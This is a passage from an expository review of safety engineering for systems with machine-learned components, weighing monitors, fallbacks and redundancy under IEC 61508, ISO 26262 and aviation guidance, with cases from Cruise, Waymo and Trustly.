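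The ground-collision avoidance system's success is limited evidence that monitors of learned perception work. Its terrain map stays accurate when the pilot is unconscious, whereas the same blocked view impaired both the Cruise car's primary system and its fallback. Terrain also doesn't move as pedestrians do. Measuring the system's coverage requires counting the ground collisions it failed to prevent as well as those it prevented.

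### Fallback in online services

An online service can often detect a failure more easily than a car can, because a missing or late answer is obvious. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* describes such a system at Trustly, a payments company that uses models to assess the risk of fraud. When a bank's data is missing, the system falls back to models that don't need it. If every model server is down, it uses a small model built into the main application.

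The paper compares the fallbacks with the main model using the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds fraud without flagging legitimate payments. The fallbacks scored at most about 9% below the main model, except for the built-in model, which scored 58% below it. Fewer than one payment in ten million reached the built-in model.

These figures measure the fallback's quality and how rarely the system needs its last resort. They do not show how many fraudulent payments the architecture prevented, because the paper does not compare failure rates with and without it. The score also measures the model's general performance, and payments during an outage may be different, especially if fraudsters try to exploit the outage.

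Demand can also be correlated, as when Trustly's requests surge on weekends with American football games and some answers arrive late. In the paper's example, a service with 300 milliseconds to respond can make three attempts of 100 milliseconds each. If each attempt independently timed out 1% of the time, all three would fail once in a million requests. During a surge, however, the same overload can delay all three, and the repeated attempts add to the load.

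A service built on a language model can similarly switch to another model or provider after an error message or a timeout. This covers outages but not wrong answers that arrive on time. Even if a monitor flags a wrong answer, the second model may repeat it, as the experiments on shared errors between language models suggest. The second provider can also become overloaded if many customers of the first switch at once. Its ordinary uptime would then overstate its reliability as a fallback, which is better measured by its failure rate on requests that arrive while the first provider is down.

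### Gaps in the record

Operators often decide what others learn about a failure. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on how it had disclosed the pedestrian accident. More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before the company briefed regulators the next day. Staff played or tried to play the full video in those briefings but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The law firm did not find that the company had intended to mislead regulators. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Anyone who relied on that clip would have recorded a collision that another driver caused and missed the failure of the fallback.

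Written crash reports have similar gaps. Jang used a language model to classify operators' descriptions of crashes. In 46% of the crashes where a structured field named a police agency, the description did not mention police involvement and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police.

Different observers also count different things. For the power cut, San Francisco identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, while Waymo logged 1,593 stops. Many of those stops may have been harmless, but SFMTA says its staff put running services ahead of recording incidents. SFMTA also had no access to detailed data on where the stops happened and how long they lasted, because Waymo treats that data as confidential. The city documented at least four cars that emergency crews had moved, while Waymo knew of two.

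Crash statistics also leave out near misses. During its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five involved a collision. The other 1,108 could help estimate how often the cars' safeguards worked, but only if someone checked what the primary system had done and how close each car came to the pedestrian.

The software changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo's total grew from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, and during that time the company updated its fleet after the power cut. The overall crash rate therefore combines data from different software versions, and a safeguard's coverage may have changed with each one.

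Finally, a comparison with human drivers cannot isolate the safeguard's effect, because it has no control group of similar driverless cars on similar roads without the safeguard. Running such a group may be too dangerous. When an operator improves a safeguard, it could instead install the update in a randomly chosen half of its fleet first and compare the two halves. Stops and requests for help are frequent enough for this comparison, but serious injuries are too rare, since Waymo's whole record contains only three crashes that caused them.

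## How standards and assurance specialists use the numbers

Before a system goes into service, someone has to decide how much credit to give its monitor or second channel, usually without field data. Safety standards have rules for this decision, and those rules give calculated failure probabilities less weight than an engineer who has just completed a fault tree analysis might expect.

### Risk reduction in IEC 61508

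IEC 61508 grades each safety function by a safety integrity level, or SIL. A safety function is the whole chain that prevents one kind of accident, such as the sensor, the software and the brakes together. The level limits how often that chain may fail dangerously:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per million hours, if demands are more frequent |
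|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

The car with its original monitor and fallback fails on 0.00244 of demands. If it had to brake for an obstacle only once a year, it would fall in the SIL 2 band. But it meets an obstacle every 50 hours, so the right-hand column applies. Its failure rate is 0.00244 / 50 per hour, or 49 failures per million hours, which is about five times the limit even for SIL 1.

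The calculations engineers submit to show that a system meets these limits mainly cover random hardware failures. For design faults, which include every software fault, IEC 61508 prescribes development and test methods that get stricter as the required safety integrity level rises. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) believe that the functional safety standards forbid or strongly discourage designs with an explicit probability of missing a safety requirement. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles even when all its code is correct does not fit the standards' approach.

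If a monitor is sufficiently independent of the learned component, engineers can treat the learned component as having no safety role. They must then develop the monitor to the level that the learned component would have needed. The requirement now applies to the monitor and its fallback, and it is no easier to meet. In the running example, a radar check that misses 5% of obstacles would have to meet it.

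IEC 61508 gives less credit for redundancy than multiplying failure probabilities would. Under part 2 of the standard, two sufficiently independent elements that each meet the design-fault requirements of one safety integrity level can together count as one level higher, and engineers can use this rule only once. If one level represents a tenfold reduction in failure probability, the rule gives the same benefit as a beta factor of 0.1, meaning that 10% of an element's failures affect both elements. Multiplying two failure probabilities of 0.001 would instead give a thousandfold reduction.

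### Splitting a requirement in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. QM, for ordinary quality management, ranks below A. Engineers may split a requirement between two independent elements if each can satisfy it alone. The grades of the two parts must add up to the original grade, counting QM as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4. For example, a D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

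If each level stood for a factor of ten in failure probability, adding levels would amount to multiplying probabilities, as one does for independent failures. The analogy is loose because ISO 26262 assigns no failure probability to software. ISO 26262 lets two ASIL B elements together meet an ASIL D requirement, a gain of two levels, which is more generous than the one-level gain in IEC 61508. However, the targets for random hardware failures and the requirements for integrating the two elements stay at the original level.

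The split is valid only if no common cause can defeat both elements and a failure of one cannot spread to the other. Engineers look for shared power supplies, sensors, processors and software libraries, and remove any they find. Running the same software twice does not normally meet these conditions. Because this analysis examines the system's parts, it can easily miss common causes outside the system, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge.

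A learned detector can also miss an overturned lorry without malfunctioning. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the limits of a system that works as designed. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating such misses like component failures. Under ISO 26262, a combination of three or more independent faults counts as safe, so three differently designed networks might then need no further protection against wrong outputs. Their proposal requires the networks to fail independently, but experiments with networks and language models give little reason to expect this. In the example with 5% hard demands, all three detectors miss the same obstacle on 0.04% of demands, 400 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

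### Rules written for learned components

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements; those will come in its successor, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists architectures among the subjects of TS 22440's first part. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

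ISO published PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. According to ISO's *Road vehicles*, the specification's scope includes architectural measures to control failures and the evidence that a safety argument needs.

Limits are firmer in aviation. Its guidelines grade equipment by how a failure could affect safety, from A (catastrophic) through C (major) to E (no effect). In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, initially accepts nothing above level C inside a learned component on an aircraft. It also rules out lowering the level of any item inside such a component, so if three networks and a voter form one component, each network keeps the full level, however diverse the three are.

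Under ARP4754, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, an item developed to level A and an independent one developed to level C can together protect against a catastrophic failure. In principle, a learned component could therefore take part in a critical function if conventional equipment outside it, such as a monitor, is developed to level A.

EASA also says that when a safety assessment is quantitative, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. One approach adds the model's error on the training data to a bound on how much worse it may do on new data. EASA points out that such errors are averages. A model with an average error of 1% could still fail on every image in some condition that makes up 1% of the profile. In a footnote, EASA concedes that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging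 and needs further investigation. The footnote cites the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, which puts probabilistic assessment first among its seven main challenges.

Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint guideline, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft also stops at level C for aircraft, and it covers only supervised models that do not learn in service. For air traffic systems, it would go one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper. These limits do not establish how much a given architecture contributes to safety. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) complain that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how architecture should affect the allocation of safety requirements.

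The aviation rules are also unfinished. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the joint guideline as a draft, with a target date of 31 December, six months later than planned. EASA (2026) took comments until August on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous applications. EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act.

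### Three views of what a safety case can rest on

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Most specialists in this debate would write one, but they disagree about which evidence it should mainly rely on.

Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to rest on parts that engineers understand almost completely. Nobody understands a trained network that well, and testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so they give the network's reliability little or no weight when arguing that a design is safe. They borrow the pattern from nuclear power. One system runs the plant, another steers it back when it approaches its limits, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee the safety target. The other two make shutdowns rare, which matters because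 a shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

The equivalent in a car is a primary system that uses machine learning, a separate safety layer that may also use machine-learned perception, and a conventionally engineered emergency brake. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby favour a version with several emergency guards, each for particular driving conditions.

Dong and colleagues argue that a learned component's behaviour is so uncertain that the safety case needs explicit probabilities. In their example of an underwater robot that inspects equipment, they trace hazards, such as coming too close to the equipment, back to component failures, such as misclassifying an object. A fault tree turns the tolerable probability of the hazard into a limit for the classifier, and their cell-based method estimates whether the classifier meets it. They would base the tolerable probability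 on the record of human divers and remote operators, but they expect this data to be scarce. They develop the argument only for classification, and leave the robot's localisation, object tracking and detection timing for later.

Others rely mainly on evidence about how developers built the system, which is the established approach to aircraft software. DO-178C, the main guideline, warns that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate that a safety assessment can use. The SAE and EUROCAE draft applies this idea to learned models. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. Developers qualify a model by meeting objectives for requirements, data and training. The draft still uses performance thresholds, but passing one is not a claim about how often the aircraft will fail.

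UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, puts more weight on the safety argument. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), each safety claim needs evidence and reasoning, and the documentation covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigation.

### Can a simple guard judge a complex scene?

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a guard simple enough to assure may be too simple to help. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead addresses only some of those categories. When the American Automobile Association tested current emergency brakes, they gave some protection in rear-end collisions but none when cars met side-on at intersections. If a guard covers only the hazards behind 70% of the primary's dangerous failures, it leaves the other 30% unaddressed even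 if it works perfectly.

One could reply that an emergency guard does not need to know how a dangerous situation arose, because the only useful responses in the last second are to brake or to swerve. Someone would still have to show that the guard always chooses correctly between them.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose matching the guard to the conditions. Radar and hard braking may suit dense traffic, while a motorway needs a guard that looks further ahead and controls speed. The car then has to recognise which conditions it is in, which they think may be simple enough to do without machine learning. But according to the National Academies report, a detector of operating conditions that relies on learned perception will make mistakes too. So will a detector of unfamiliar objects, because a network may not represent the feature that makes an object new. Which view holds depends partly on the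 condition. Satellite positioning and a map can distinguish a motorway from a side street, but fog is harder to detect.

A crude guard can also intervene too often. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a primary that recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A learned safety layer could have changed lanes earlier. It needs only modest assurance, because the emergency guard still acts if that layer fails.

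Sometimes it is easier to change the task. A driverless shuttle bus on a closed track does not need sophisticated perception, so a conventional guard may be enough. Changing the task is probably the most reliable option, but it does not help a company that wants to run taxis in a city.

### Can engineers argue independence from the design?

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both assume that a design analysis can show elements to be sufficiently independent, and both reward elements that pass such an analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby object that some situations are hard for any perception system, and that these do not become rare as a test set grows. For example, they doubt that any test set before the Cruise accident included pedestrians thrown under a car's wheels.

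The defense of the standards is that design analysis removes real common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable. They object only to claiming a large, specific benefit, so they use diversity to reduce how often the emergency guard has to act. If diversity provides little benefit, the car brakes hard more often, but the safety claim still holds.

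EASA asks for particular care with redundancy and suggests checking that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. This is better than inspecting the design alone, though it works best for components that fail often. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 1% of images. In 10,000 independent test images, both should be wrong on about one image if they are independent, and on about five if their errors have a correlation of 0.04. A test of this size is usually enough to distinguish the two cases. Networks that rarely fail can complete a long test without a shared error and still be far from independent, like the versions in Butler and Finelli's year-long test.

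### Is a weak number better than none?

Dong and colleagues needed a reliability figure for the classifier to divide the robot's safety target among its parts and to work out whether a better classifier or a better propeller would help more. A rough figure may be enough for those purposes. Using it to show that the robot is safe is riskier, because readers may remember the number and forget its assumptions. In some of Dong and colleagues' examples, the estimated failure probability was well below the error on test data.

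Bloomfield and Rushby consider the statistical evidence reasonable for establishing trust in the learned component itself. They find it less satisfactory from their own perspective and would also want run-time checks. Dong and colleagues list their assumptions and propose updating the key estimates during operation. They also doubt that any equally rigorous method makes weaker assumptions. Even if they are right, the most rigorous available estimate can still be too optimistic.

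Process evidence has a different weakness. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process perfectly. Adversarial training, a common way to make a network more robust by training it on deliberately altered inputs, may be an example. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, it helped the underwater robot's classifier but lowered average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 on a ground robot that had to recognise traffic signs. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss may outweigh the gain in robustness. A checklist that recorded only whether developers had used adversarial training would not have shown this loss.

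Defenders of the process approach can point out that the SAE and EUROCAE draft sets performance thresholds as well as process requirements, and that it caps learned components at level C, which keeps them out of the most dangerous roles. The cap limits the harm from an error without requiring an estimate of how likely the error is. But it also means that the approach offers little yet for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

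Bloomfield and Rushby also use numbers, but to express confidence in well-understood parts. If engineers already have strong grounds to believe that a system has no faults, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to predict about 100,000 more failure-free hours from 10,000 failure-free test hours. That may cover a small fleet's first year, and experience from that year then supports a prediction for the next. Koopman objects to this procedure when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, and warns that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the risk is higher early on, but reply that it must already be tolerable then and that later experience only reduces it. They say that nobody has such prior confidence in a learned component. The method therefore suits the emergency guard much better than the network it protects.

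The National Academies report explains why verification has to rely on tests whichever view one takes. Perception networks have no complete specification that a proof could show they meet, and formal proofs do not scale to large networks.

Koopman objects more broadly that no argument about a self-driving car can be logically complete, because new situations will always arise. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument can still be complete in form if it lists its uncertain steps, which engineers then monitor or accept as known risks. For example, a car that should never hit a pedestrian might also have to stay one metre away from them. Breaches of that distance are much more common than collisions, so an operator can count them and learn within weeks that an assumption was wrong.
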